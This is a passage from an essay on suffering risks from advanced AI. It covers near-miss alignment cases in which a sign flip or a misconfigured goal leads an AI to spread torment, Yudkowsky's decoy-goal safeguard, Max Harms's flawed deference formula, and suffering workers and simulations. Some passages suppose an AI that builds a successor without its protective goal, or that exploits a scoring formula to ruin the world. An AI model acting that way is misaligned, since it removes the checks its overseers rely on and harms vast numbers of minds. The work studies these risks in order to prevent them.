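But people with better intentions could take the same shortcut by pointing to a healthy, peaceful town and asking for more like it. Many people would think the result good, though it would include the town's grief and boredom and so fall short of utopia. Much of the apparent gap between m and n comes from comparing a crude hell with a perfect utopia, and the gap is smaller if both are crude. Some gap remains because a decent life requires food, safety, company and some freedom together, while severe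 deprivation of any one of them can make a person miserable.

### Whether pain is cheaper than pleasure

A builder needs only one description of a future, whether it applies to one planet or a billion, but needs energy for every mind. The forum member Wei Dai drew on this difference when he replied to cousin_it that suffering being easier to achieve doesn't necessarily mean that its maximum is greater. He wrote that the things people want besides pleasure may be complicated to describe yet require little extra matter or energy. cousin_it answered that pain is only an internal state, while human values seem to be partly about the external world, so satisfying them should take far more resources.

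Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considers the simpler case of pleasure and pain alone. He calls computer hardware optimised for pleasure "hedonium" and hardware optimised for pain "dolorium". Suppose hedonium produces H units of pleasure per joule and dolorium produces D units of pain per joule. If a civilisation uses 3 joules on hedonium for every joule on dolorium, the balance is 3H − D. This is +2 if H and D are both 1, and −7 if H is 1 and D is 10.

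Shulman assumes by default that H equals D. An experience may have to be open to reflection and connected to memory and decisions before it counts as pleasure or pain, but these requirements apply equally to both. Pain seems stronger than pleasure in our own experience, and Shulman attributes this to evolution. A deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success much more than a single act of sex increases it, so natural selection made the pain of injury more intense than the pleasure of sex. Hedonium would not have to serve reproduction, and its designers would maximize its pleasure.

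The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected in the comments that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful mental states may also outnumber pleasant ones. Severe pain is easy to induce by stimulating nerves, while pleasure seems harder. If pleasure requires a more ordered state than pain, it would take more energy to create and maintain. Shulman replied that evolution had tied pain to damage because that helped animals survive, and that designers of artificial minds needn't copy the connection. Gwern answered, much as cousin_it later did, that if a mind has goals about the outside world and receives true information about it, the only way to satisfy that mind is to put the world in order.

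In the 2017 exchange, Shulman agreed that torture takes fewer resources to produce than bliss with present technology. He suggested that evolution has made pleasure hard to trigger at will, because animals that could do so would neglect food and reproduction. Human populations with access to alcohol, for example, have evolved some resistance to it. Pain needed no similar safeguard, because no animal tries to increase its own pain. He expected that engineers with fine control over a nervous system would produce pleasures so great that people would accept about one second of the worst pain for one second of them. Christiano was more cautious and put the chance that good things can be as efficient as bad ones at probably above 25%.

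cousin_it accepted that someone could build creatures whose pleasures balance their pains, but doubted that humans would want to hand them the universe. Anyone who counts those pleasures at a discount and their pains in full will still find disvalue cheaper. The disagreement with Shulman is therefore only partly about engineering. A hedonist can be satisfied with hedonium, which should be about as easy to specify as dolorium, while people with more complex values want something else as well.

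In a reply to Shulman, Knutsson (2017) argues that the question may not be well defined. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, with "fearons" and "pridons" as the units. Nobody could answer that without knowing what one fearon is, and he thinks the same problem applies to units of pleasure and pain. One proposal defines the unit as the smallest difference a subject can notice. But engineers might then build a device that registers enormous numbers of such differences, and we might not regard it as suffering especially badly.

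The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, also points out that on some views pleasure is relief from needs and desires, so no state is better than complete contentment. If so, no pleasure could be as intense as extreme suffering, and H = D would make little sense.

Knutsson also notes that H and D leave out the cost of developing the hardware and its software. Even if hedonium and dolorium were equally efficient once running, dolorium might be easier to invent. This raises the question of description length again, but S is now compared with an equally narrow measure of pleasure instead of the whole of V. If both measures rest on the same theory of consciousness, it is hard to see why one description should be much longer than the other.

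Efficiency also matters less if nobody makes much of either substance. One commenter on Shulman's post expected that settlers competing for space would use most of their resources to reproduce, because rivals would displace any group that devoted itself to producing bliss or torment. Most of the pleasure and pain in such a future would come from minds doing other work.

### What a small error would leave

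Value fragility seems to give another reason to think that hell is easier to produce than utopia. If a slight mistake ruins a utopia but barely affects a hell, builders with imprecise tools could produce only the hell. *An even deeper atheism*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quotes Yudkowsky's version of the fragility claim, which is that the value an AI would create by following a 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness "falls off rapidly" as the specification begins to mutate.

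Yudkowsky gives three examples of how a single omission could ruin the future. If the specification leaves out boredom, an AI might replay one perfect experience forever. If it leaves out contact with reality, people might live in machines that give them false experiences. If it leaves out consciousness, there might be a busy civilisation with nobody there to enjoy it.

We can make the same three changes to a specification of suffering. One moment of agony replayed forever would still be hell, and torture in a simulation would be just as bad for its victims. Only the third change removes the suffering. Because a hell doesn't need variety or truth, errors that would spoil a utopia can leave the suffering in place.

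People disagree, however, about how much the first two errors would detract from a utopia. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with experience machines, and he himself thinks it would be worth sacrificing a lot to get a universe of bliss instead of one of paperclips. Far fewer people would accept repeated or simulated agony. As with the Boltzmann brain, part of the asymmetry is that people agree more about what is bad than about what is good.

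The comparison changes when an AI optimises very hard. Carlsmith says the closest thing to a formal argument for value fragility is extremal Goodhart, a variant of the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. A slightly wrong measure may agree well with the right one in familiar cases but diverge from it in the much larger space that a powerful optimiser searches. The outcome that scores highest on the wrong measure may be no better by the right one than an outcome chosen at random. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, and says we would need to know much more about when and why the agreement fails.

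The same reasoning applies to suffering. In many animals the hormone cortisol rises with stress, so cortisol levels are a rough measure of distress. But an AI whose final goal was to maximise cortisol could fill tanks with the hormone and would have no reason to keep the animals, so nobody would suffer. A random arrangement of matter contains practically no suffering or value. If extremal Goodhart holds, an AI that maximised a slightly wrong definition of suffering would therefore produce about as little suffering as a paperclip maximiser. An attempt to make dolorium could fail in the same way, because hardware built on a mistaken theory of consciousness might feel nothing.

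There is also disagreement about which errors an AI is likely to make. Carlsmith reports a reply from the researcher Katja Grace, who notes that human faces could also be called fragile, since a face without a nose no longer looks typical. Yet AI systems that have learned to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. An AI that had learned about human values from examples might likewise make many small errors without dropping a whole dimension such as boredom or consciousness. That would make a good future less fragile, but it would also make a learned concept of suffering more dependable for someone who wanted to use it.

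Someone who wanted to cause suffering and distrusted every theory of consciousness could still use humans and other animals, which certainly can suffer. Small errors in their living conditions would leave most of the suffering in place. The scale would be more limited, because living bodies need far more energy than optimised hardware and die if their keeper makes a serious mistake.

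## The view that nearly aligned AI is the most dangerous kind

AI developers who aim for a good future might cause an s-risk by almost succeeding. An AI with an arbitrary goal may have no use for minds that can suffer, but one that has learned most of what people value is likely to create a great many, because people value minds. A small mistake could then make those minds miserable. Brian Tomasik calls this a near miss in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He uses the term for an attempt at alignment that does enormous harm because it comes so close to working, not for an accident narrowly avoided.

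### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

In the case Tomasik calls SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect representation of V and its builders tell it to maximise V. A cosmic ray then flips a bit in the computer's memory and reverses the sign, so the AI maximises -V instead. It spreads through every galaxy it can reach and fills them with torment and whatever else people regard as evil.

Tomasik hopes this is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays, and several teams could write the goal independently and compare their versions. Human mistakes worry him slightly more. In 2016 Charles Delavan, who worked on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, told a colleague that a suspicious email to the campaign chairman was "legitimate". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". His reply helped hackers get in, whereas either the correct word or gibberish would have kept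 them out. Programmers also made a sign error while training the early language model GPT-2.

In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds brains that suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

The AI in SignFlip must know all of V, and it pursues the reverse. In MisconfiguredMinds, the AI needs to know how to build minds, and it aims to create a great many that it wrongly classes as happy. It may later realize that these minds are miserable and that its builders would be appalled. Tomasik expects a capable AI to understand what people had meant, but this wouldn't help unless the AI also cared about what they meant.

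He expects far denser suffering in SignFlip than in MisconfiguredMinds, because the SignFlip AI searches for the arrangement of matter that is worst by human standards, while the suffering in MisconfiguredMinds is only a side effect. If SignFlip produced 10,000 times as much suffering from the same resources, it would account for most of the expected suffering from the two scenarios unless MisconfiguredMinds were more than 10,000 times as likely.

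MisconfiguredMinds also requires an error that destroys happiness but preserves consciousness. If extremal Goodhart holds, an AI that searched hard for whatever best fitted a slightly wrong description of a happy mind might produce something that isn't a mind at all. But AI systems might produce creatures that are a little odd but content if they learn about values as reliably as they learn about faces. Tomasik considers the scenario too simple and only slightly more realistic than SignFlip.

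In both cases, campaigns to widen moral concern could increase suffering. If campaigners persuade humanity to care about insects, an AI with the sign of its values reversed will torment ants and cockroaches as well as people. In MisconfiguredMinds, concern for animals could increase the number of victims. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so on Tomasik's admittedly crude estimate an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Anyone who values a cow at more than 1/28 of a person would therefore find more suffering in a future full of misconfigured cow minds than in one full of misconfigured human minds.

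The safest values to give an AI also depend on the kind of error. If its goal counted happiness but not suffering, the reversed goal would be a universe without happiness, which might be empty. But without a reversal, the AI would try to create vast numbers of happy minds and might misconfigure them. An AI whose only goal was to reduce suffering would have no reason to create minds, but if that goal were reversed, the AI would try to increase suffering, which would be catastrophic.

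Tomasik finds near misses in ordinary life too. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free, so hunters trap animals to sell to them, sometimes recapturing the same ones. This trade wouldn't exist if nobody cared about animals. However, he thinks basic human instincts, which an AI might lack, prevent the very worst failures of this kind, since it is hard to imagine most people coming to want as much suffering as possible.

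### How the risk varies with effort

Tomasik argues that if nobody did any alignment research, the result would be something like a paperclip maximiser, and the risk of a near miss would be practically zero. Perfect research would produce a fully aligned AI, and the risk would again be zero. The risk peaks somewhere in between. He compares this to the Laffer curve, on which a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of either 0% or 100%. Further research would increase the risk if humanity has not yet reached the peak, and reduce it if humanity has passed it.

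The two endpoints don't determine the peak's height or position. In the earlier 10,000-bit example, the chance of getting -V by accident peaks at one half, when only the sign bit is missing, and falls quickly on either side. Much cruder work could produce errors like MisconfiguredMinds, so their curve would probably be wider, though the suffering would be less dense.

Tomasik thinks that people who worry about near misses could achieve more by studying how to avoid them than by changing the total amount of alignment research. He doesn't recommend reducing that amount, and he notes that alignment has major benefits on many moral views, because without it nobody would optimise for things like happiness.

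Tomasik is also unsure that nearly aligned AI is the most dangerous kind overall, because the curve leaves out suffering from other causes. An AI that built misconfigured minds might still know enough about human values to avoid the worst agonies, such as torture or being eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to avoid simulating them if the results were useful. A nearly aligned AI might also misunderstand sentience and create far fewer sentient minds than a fully aligned one, which would perhaps mean less suffering. SignFlip and similar cases could be bad enough to outweigh these considerations even if they are very unlikely, but he says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion.

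### One chance in a million

Tomasik illustrates the danger of SignFlip with a calculation. Let 1 stand for the greatest amount of suffering anyone could produce, and suppose that the future will by default contain one millionth of that. Builders are considering whether to give an AI an explicit concern for suffering. If this works, suffering falls to 0 at best. If the sign flips, which happens with probability p, suffering rises to 1. Expected suffering with the concern is therefore at least p, compared with one millionth without it. Adding the concern would increase expected suffering if p were greater than one in a million, and would multiply it by at least a thousand if p were one in a thousand.

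The same calculation favours giving an AI goals about things that are rare and good. If the default future contained a millionth of the possible happiness, an AI that maximised happiness could increase it a millionfold, while one that minimised it could remove only that millionth. Suffering is also rare compared with what is possible, but people want less of it, so an AI that minimised it could improve the future only slightly, while one that maximised it could make the future enormously worse.

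The threshold is the assumed share of suffering in the default future. If that share were 1%, a sign flip would have to be more than 1% likely to outweigh the benefit. Nobody knows the share or can measure whether p is one in a thousand or one in a billion, so the calculation doesn't settle what builders should do. It also attributes the whole risk of a flip to specifying concern for suffering. If the AI already had the rest of V, including people's horror of humiliation and betrayal, a flip would be terrible even without that concern.

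Tomasik suspects that concern for suffering is quite positive, at least among people who might go on to study such questions. He is less sure about deliberately writing it into an AI, and he does not say whether it does more harm than good overall.

### A pit around a peak

In the 2017 LessWrong discussion of Daniel's talk, cousin_it described a similar idea as a landscape in which height represents how good a superintelligence would be for us. Most of it is a flat plain of paperclip maximisers and other AIs that simply kill everyone. A tall, sharp peak represents success, and around it lies an astronomically deep pit containing many AIs that are almost right. cousin_it argued that we should compare the pit with the peak, and would prefer the plain if the pit were more likely than the peak.

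The severity of astronomical suffering matters as much as its likelihood. cousin_it suggested that one hell might cancel out a hundred successes. If so, trying to align AI is worthwhile only if success is more than a hundred times as likely as hell.

Another user, Lumifer, objected that the opposite of a good future is nowhere near it. In Lumifer's example, a near miss for someone who wants chocolate ice cream is strawberry, not ghost pepper extract. A third user replied that the AIs producing the two futures are close in design even though their effects are far apart, because a program that returns a value and one that returns its negative can differ by a single character. But we can't infer from this closeness how likely the error is. Programmers often mistype characters, and they are more likely to catch a mistake that makes the program do the reverse of what they wanted. Lumifer also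 complained that cousin_it had gone from saying that some small omissions would be unacceptable to saying that any omission would produce a hell. cousin_it conceded that not every omission would.

In a separate exchange, cousin_it defended this view against someone who thought that failed alignment would typically kill everyone. That person argued that an AI might seize control of its own reward signal, or a process inside it might take over in pursuit of some alien goal. In their view, neither outcome requires people, and the concept of a person is too complicated for an AI to preserve by luck, so if humans survive, alignment has probably succeeded. cousin_it replied that a nearly aligned AI could keep people alive but shut them out of something important.

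Suppose alignment succeeds with probability 20%. If 5% of failures leave people alive, the probability that people survive with a misaligned AI is 0.8 × 0.05 = 4%, so one in six futures with survivors involves a misaligned AI. If half of all failures leave people alive, two in three do. The disagreement is about that share. Even a low share wouldn't rule out MisconfiguredMinds, in which an AI could kill everyone now living and then fill the universe with its own defective creatures.

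### The dartboard

Michael St Jules (2021) asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, whether safety research that prevents extinction could make s-risks more likely. It might, because some AIs that would kill everyone have goals with little connection to consciousness and would cause no astronomical suffering.

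Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who declared a conflict of interest, answered that an AI might try to do what a human wants, something vaguely related to that, or something totally random. He doubted that a totally random goal was realistic, even without a community of safety researchers, because everyone wants AI to do what they intend. He expected obvious techniques to get builders to a vaguely related goal, but no further.

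Byrnes compared trying to align AI to throwing darts. The bullseye is worth a lot of points, some other parts of the board have very negative scores, and missing the board scores zero. If people would otherwise miss the board, improving their aim could be harmful. Byrnes thought they would hit the board anyway, so better aim would bring them closer to the bullseye.

St Jules was not convinced of either claim. He saw a continuum between random goals and human ones, with no clear boundary between the range where research might be harmful and the range where it helps. Even close to full alignment, a slightly better aligned AI might be more interested in sentience and create more minds, or get into more conflicts with other agents.

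Their disagreement depends partly on where the bad areas of the board are. Suppose the board has a radius of 10 cm, the bullseye has a radius of 1 cm, and the ring around the bullseye, out to 2 cm, corresponds to cousin_it's pit. If throws scatter around the centre in a bell curve, we can use the spread (the standard deviation in each direction) to calculate what share of them land in each area.

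| Spread of throws | Bullseye | Pit | Rest of the board | Off the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0.1% | 0.4% | 11% | 88% |
| 6 cm | 1% | 4% | 70% | 25% |
| 1.5 cm | 20% | 39% | 41% | 0% |
| 1 cm | 39% | 47% | 14% | 0% |
| 0.4 cm | 96% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

With a spread of 1.5 cm, nearly every dart already hits the board, yet improving the aim to 1 cm raises the chance of hitting the pit from 39% to 47%. So even if Byrnes is right that nobody will miss the board, it doesn't follow that better aim reduces s-risk. If the bad areas were scattered evenly across the board, however, better aim would reduce the chance of hitting one once nearly all the darts were landing on the board. No one knows where the bad areas are in the space of real AI designs.

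Byrnes also limited his claim about random goals to the kind of AI he works on and considers most likely. He thought an AI of another design might develop a goal such as making its whole field of view white, even after its builders had made reasonable efforts to prevent this. People who expect that kind of failure have more reason to worry about improving builders' aim when it is very poor to begin with.

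He accepted that an AI aligned with the full range of human values would bring two risks that others don't, sign errors and threats from other AIs. But he thought sign errors were less of a problem than they sound in the brain-like designs he studies, where the same signals might mark both final goals and useful steps towards them. If all of these signals reversed at once, the AI would avoid having good ideas and would be hopeless at carrying out any plan, even a terrible one. SignFlip requires a narrower fault that reverses the final goal but leaves the AI competent.

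Byrnes added that safety research includes asking whether anyone should try to give an AI the full range of human values. St Jules replied that this question is hard to separate in practice from the question of how to do it, because research on how AI can learn values may help someone try even if most researchers come to think that trying is too risky. Byrnes thought most current technical work was beneficial on some reasonable views and harmless on the rest. St Jules thought the harm and the benefit were usually too uncertain to compare.

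### Designing AI to stay away from the pit

Yudkowsky proposes on Arbital that builders keep an AI's design far from any design that would lead to a hyperexistential catastrophe. An AI that explicitly represents human values, V, breaks this rule because a single reversal would make it pursue -V. An extortionist could also use that representation to find the most effective threat against the AI.

He first considers adding a decoy. The builders give the AI the goal U = V + W, where W makes some harmless event the worst possible outcome, such as the existence of a piece of paper with a particular meaningless string of characters on it. Suppose the worst torture scores −1,000 on V and each such piece of paper scores −1,000,000 on W. If the sign of U flips, these scores become +1,000 and +1,000,000, so the AI fills the universe with paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. The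 decoy works only if the flip affects the whole of U. If it affected V alone, the AI would pursue W − V, avoiding the paper and creating the torture.

Yudkowsky thinks the decoy would fail for another reason. While U is working properly, the AI regards the paper as a disaster, and it can see that nobody would produce the paper if U didn't single it out. U therefore gives the AI a reason to change its own goals, which an agent normally tries to preserve. The easiest way to prevent the disaster is to build a successor without W, which removes the protection.

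The fix is to choose an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting W would no longer prevent it, so the AI would have a reason to keep W in its goal and prevent the event directly. The builders would have to choose the weight of W carefully so that the AI spent a little effort on prevention without neglecting V.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, has suggested a different safeguard. Let G be a score between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and let X be a trivial feature that the AI can set to 1 or −1. The AI maximises X × G, so it sets X to 1 and makes the world as good as possible. If the sign flips, it maximises −X × G, which it can do by setting X to −1 and creating the same good world. This protects against a reversal of the whole product, but not against an error inside G that gives high scores to terrible worlds.

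Yudkowsky prefers that early AI systems not represent full human values. Such an AI would perform a limited task and avoid every significant effect on the world that its operators hadn't approved. Its goal would not describe anything worse than death, so reversing the goal wouldn't make the AI try to create a hell. He thinks it could still kill everyone, because anything powerful enough to save the world is close in design to something that could destroy it. But he thinks builders can keep their designs much further from ones that would create a hell than from ones that would cause extinction.

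It would follow that an early AI shouldn't try to learn human values in general. In the forum exchange, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he basically agreed with the principle. St Jules asked whether it made value-learning research risky, including work on inferring people's goals from their behaviour. Kokotajlo said it did, but that many other factors mattered.

A reader of the Arbital entry found it hard to imagine how an AI could learn what people value without learning what they disvalue. To learn whether you value being free of pain, for example, it has to compare that with being in pain. Yudkowsky offers a partial answer, which is that people could train the AI on examples in which death and fates worse than death are both labelled "bad". The AI would then learn which outcomes to avoid, but not how to rank them. If its goal were reversed, it would seek bad outcomes without preferring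 torture to death. He admits that some simple fault might still lead it to V. An AI that has read what people write will also know much about what they dread, so labels could at most keep that knowledge out of its goal.

Another reader pointed out a drawback of this protection. An AI that doesn't distinguish death from worse fates will have no preference between them if it has to choose, and would have no reason to help a severely ill person who was begging to die. Removing the worst outcomes from the AI's goal makes a sign error less dangerous, but it also makes the AI less able to prevent those outcomes when they have some other cause.

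Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, wants to go further and give AI no values of its own. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he argues that the only safe AI is one that defers entirely to its human operators, lets them modify it and doesn't mind if they shut it down. He says no AI company is working on this. Elsewhere he has argued that builders could recover more easily from a near miss when aiming for deference than when aiming for goodness.

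Harms's own attempt to define deference mathematically contained a dangerous minus sign. He had proposed that an AI should maximise a person's power. The AI's score was how well things turned out by her values when she acted on them, minus how well they turned out by her values when she acted on values drawn at random. Harms later realised that an AI able to tell whether her actions matched her values could score highly by serving her when they didn't match and making the world as bad as possible when they did. Since people's actions usually reflect their values, the formula rewarded the AI for ruining the actual world. None of the researchers who read his work appeared to have noticed. Harms withdrew the definition and called the mistake very weak evidence that s-risks from sign errors are real.

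## The view that vast suffering needs no one to want it

In a near miss, an AI cares about minds but gets something wrong. Sotala and Gloor argue that astronomical suffering could also come from an AI whose goal has nothing to do with minds, if creatures able to suffer are useful to it. Such an AI would need no model of human values and no wish to hurt anyone. They describe three routes: suffering subroutines, mind crime and flawed realisation. The third fits only in part, because the AI has to know a good deal about what people value.

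### Workers that suffer

A suffering subroutine is a process that suffers while doing useful work inside a larger system. An AI that made paperclips on a galactic scale would need miners, builders and engineers, which might be robots or programs without bodies. Sotala and Gloor, like Baumann, argue from the evolution of pain, which suggests to them that pain may be the simplest way to steer a worker away from damage. Humans have some empathy for those who work for them, but empathy evolved among creatures that needed each other, and an AI without rivals might have no reason to develop it.

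The workers might also feel little pleasure to offset their pain. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape, while positive emotions encourage open-ended activities, such as play, that build skills and friendships. An AI that assigned every task and supplied every tool might find the specific responses useful but have no use for play.

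Even an AI that counted suffering as bad might accept it. Sotala and Gloor consider one with the classical utilitarian goal of maximising total happiness minus suffering. One of Bostrom's estimates is that delay in colonising space loses 10^14 potential lives per second, or about 9 × 10^18 per day. If painless colonisation robots took a day longer to design than suffering ones, the AI would use the suffering ones unless their misery outweighed the happiness of all those lives. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, suggests that an AI willing to cooperate with people who prioritise reducing suffering could perhaps avoid most of it by giving up a modest share of the happiness it would otherwise create, for instance no more than 15%.

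This route assumes that programs can be conscious, and that those simple enough to be useful workers can suffer. On some theories, suffering requires a self-model in which the system represents itself as the one having the experience, and most workers might lack one. If much simpler algorithms can suffer, an AI that took no care to avoid them would probably run a great many.

### Simulated minds

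In mind crime, the AI runs simulations to gain knowledge, as Daniel's paperclip maximiser does. It might simulate human beings in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in different situations to learn about psychology or sociology, and then delete them. If it reran the evolution of life on Earth to study aliens, every run would repeat the suffering of wild animals.

Sotala and Gloor include two further cases under this heading that do involve cruelty. In one, someone creates suffering minds for blackmail. In the other, the builders of the first superintelligence give every living person a planet or galaxy to rule without restrictions, and some of them are sadists. Both cases are agential in Baumann's terms, so they don't support the claim that nobody has to want the suffering.

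The risk of mind crime depends on the assumptions that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a suffering creature suffers too, and that the AI needs that much detail. Pollsters predict elections without simulating voters' inner lives, and a superintelligence might be able to predict people or aliens from equally coarse models. But mind crime doesn't require pain to be an efficient way to run a worker. If pain affected how animals behaved, a faithful simulation of their evolution would have to include something that did the same job, even if it was inefficient.

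### Values that are mostly right

In flawed realisation, the AI pursues most of what people value but has a flaw that drastically changes the outcome. MisconfiguredMinds is one version. Sotala and Gloor also worry about an AI that learns the wrong things from human history. In Victorian London, opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth argued that it might cause improper sexual dreams, and thought preventing these mattered more than relieving the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to such values could fill the universe with people and refuse to relieve their suffering. An AI might also pick up the human tendency to celebrate cruelty.

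This route requires the fewest assumptions about consciousness, because the AI is trying to create conscious beings and could raise biological humans. It also requires the AI to know more about human values than the other routes do, since an AI that knew nothing of them would never arrive at a view such as a Victorian objection to anaesthesia.

### Factory farming

People already cause suffering on a large scale without wanting it. They slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. That was 1.85% more than the year before, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Fish are harder to count because official statistics record them by weight. In *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, Mood, Lara and colleagues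 (2023) divided the tonnages by typical weights at slaughter and estimated that 124 billion farmed fish were killed in 2019, with a range of 78 to 171 billion.

Some of these animals live in better conditions than others. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) estimates that 74% of the world's land livestock, or about 23 billion animals at any one time, live on factory farms, as do 99% of those in the United States. It describes the worldwide figure as very uncertain.

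Chicken farmers gain nothing from the birds' pain. Chickens that grow quickly are cheaper to raise, so breeders select for growth, and the birds often suffer from muscle pain, lameness and organ failure. The Stockholm Environment Institute reports that birds from slower-growing breeds each experience at least 33 fewer hours of intense pain. According to Sentient Media, switching to these breeds would prevent 15 to 100 hours of suffering per bird and add about $1 per kilogram to the price of the meat. If a chicken yields two kilograms, preventing an hour of suffering costs 2 to 13 cents.

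Few British chicken producers have switched to higher standards. The Royal Veterinary College's *New research from the RVC reveals differing views* lists the main reasons as cost, environmental impact, and a mismatch between what consumers buy and what they understand. Some of the apparent indifference may therefore be ignorance, which doesn't make the birds any better off.

### How far the example carries

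Chickens evolved the capacity to suffer long before anyone farmed them, and the cheapest way to get chicken meat was to raise a whole chicken. An AI designing workers from scratch could leave that capacity out. Factory farming is good evidence that even people who dislike cruelty will permit a great deal of it when minds able to suffer already exist and treating them badly saves money. It's much weaker evidence that a designer who could choose any kind of mind would create ones that suffer.

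Efficiency can also end suffering. Sotala and Gloor report Ben West's argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy", and would give up factory farming if growing meat from cell cultures became cheaper. Industrial machinery similarly reduced the demand for slaves and forced labour. West doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because the most convenient way to make an entertaining game might be to fill it with sentient characters for players to hurt.

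The example carries over best to minds copied from evolved ones. Bostrom imagines an economy in which most minds are uploads, software copies of human brains, that work all the time. Happy uploads might not be the most productive, and if anxious ones did better, competition would favour anxiety. The economist Robin Hanson expects uploads to be generally happy even though they would spend most of their time working. Sotala and Gloor reply that his optimism depends on what is profitable also happening to be good for the workers. Human brains already have a capacity for pain, as chickens did, so the owner of the uploads would have to act to remove it.

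### Locking in present-day values

Alignment might not help if an AI learns the values that permit factory farming. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) divide the risks of AI-driven suffering into human misuse, uncontrolled misaligned AI, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values, and they consider the last the most overlooked. They argue that aligning a powerful AI with society's current values and practices "would not amount to genuine moral alignment" and could make society's moral blind spots permanent. Their examples include an AI that expands factory farming, spreads wild animals and their suffering, or replicates human lives that contain severe chronic suffering.

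An AI of this kind would have a fairly accurate model of human values, including how little weight people give a chicken's pain when they shop. It might learn different values if its builders relied on what people say about cruelty, or on what they would conclude after more thought. The paper's warning applies mainly to AI that bases its values on what people do now and prevents them from changing their minds later.

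The examples are not equally likely to last. If all people want is cheap meat, an AI serving that wish would stop farming chickens once cultured meat cost less. But many people value wilderness for its own sake and would not accept a painless substitute. An AI that honoured this preference would have no reason to stop spreading wildlife, even with better technology. Other items on the paper's list, such as unemployment and addictive products, would be serious harms but far smaller in scale than an s-risk.

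### Forecasts about digital minds

Most of these scenarios require computers that can host minds that suffer. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people about this in early 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told participants to count only those with at least roughly a human's capacity to fare well or badly.

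| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% |
| Will one exist by 2030? | 20% |
| Will one exist by 2050? | 50% |
| Will one exist by 2100? | 65% |

The remaining questions asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. On that assumption, the median estimate was that digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years.

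The median estimate of the share of digital minds that humans would create intentionally was 37%, but few people gave an answer close to that. One large group expected almost none to be created intentionally, another expected most or all to be, and a smaller group answered near 50%. The first group thought consciousness could emerge unnoticed as a side effect of building systems for other purposes. The second thought that once people understood what makes a system conscious, they would create most conscious systems on purpose.

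Participants leaned slightly towards expecting digital minds to have good lives overall. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 4 (neutral) to 7 (strongly positive), the median was 5, and 20% of those who answered expected welfare to be negative on balance. Optimists said that happier systems might be more productive or easier to sell, and that digital minds might be able to alter themselves to avoid bad experiences. Pessimists mentioned neglect, monotonous work, the lack of legal protection, and training that relies on punishment.

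Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. They cite a larger survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), in which the median date for a 50% chance of such systems was 2050 among both AI researchers and the American public. This agreement is somewhat reassuring about the timing, but nobody in either group has had such a forecast checked against the outcome. The welfare question covers only the first ten years, when most participants expected companies to be the main producers of digital minds, so it has little bearing on how an AI in control of several galaxies would treat its workers. A positive balance of welfare also wouldn't rule out an s-risk.

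### Whether an efficient AI would have any use for pain

Gloor himself allows that an AI might build all its workers, factories and supercomputers in ways that don't permit suffering. A mind in pain is a very specific arrangement of matter, and an AI looking for the best way to mine an asteroid may have no use for one. For suffering to arise this way, the best worker would have to be conscious, work better with pain than without it, and be in pain often enough to matter. Animals can remain in agony long after they can do anything about an injury, but a careful engineer would remove pain that served no purpose. On this view, even suffering that the AI doesn't intend would require a very specific set of conditions.

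Gloor replies that evolution has produced many sentient minds, which "weakly suggests" that some of the easiest minds to build can suffer. He adds that an AI with no preference against suffering would create them for even the slightest benefit. Suppose a painless worker does one unit of work per joule and a suffering worker does 1 + e. An indifferent AI would choose whichever was more efficient, so it would choose the suffering worker if e were a billionth and the painless one if e were minus a billionth. Its indifference means it wouldn't avoid creating suffering workers, but we can't infer from that whether e is positive.

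The evidence from evolution is hard to weigh. Sotala and Gloor cite a committee of the US National Research Council which held that at least all vertebrates should be considered capable of pain. But vertebrates have a common ancestor, so their pain might go back to a single origin. If octopuses or insects also feel pain, and their lineages acquired it separately, that would be better evidence that pain is a natural solution to the problem of avoiding damage. People born without the ability to feel pain tend to injure themselves badly, even though they can learn which things are dangerous. This suggests that information alone isn't enough to protect humans, but human brains evolved to rely on pain. Evolution can only modify what already exists, so engineers may find solutions that it didn't, as they did when they used wheels instead of legs to move heavy loads.

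Pain might also have a substitute that works equally well. In *Avoiding Ethical Catastrophes* (2026), the philosopher David Pearce proposes replacing pain throughout the living world with "information-sensitive gradients of bliss", so that a creature would notice an injury as a drop from great happiness to less. The arithmetic of machine learning gives this idea some support. Suppose a robot receives +5 for every hour it works and −5 for every hour it spends damaged. If its designers add 6 to both numbers, it receives 11 and 1. Neither number is negative now, but the gap is still 10, so the same behaviour earns the highest score over a fixed number of hours. But this also shows that a negative reward isn't in itself pain. Whatever makes a signal hurt must lie elsewhere in the system, and it could be tied to something useful, such as the power to interrupt every other activity.

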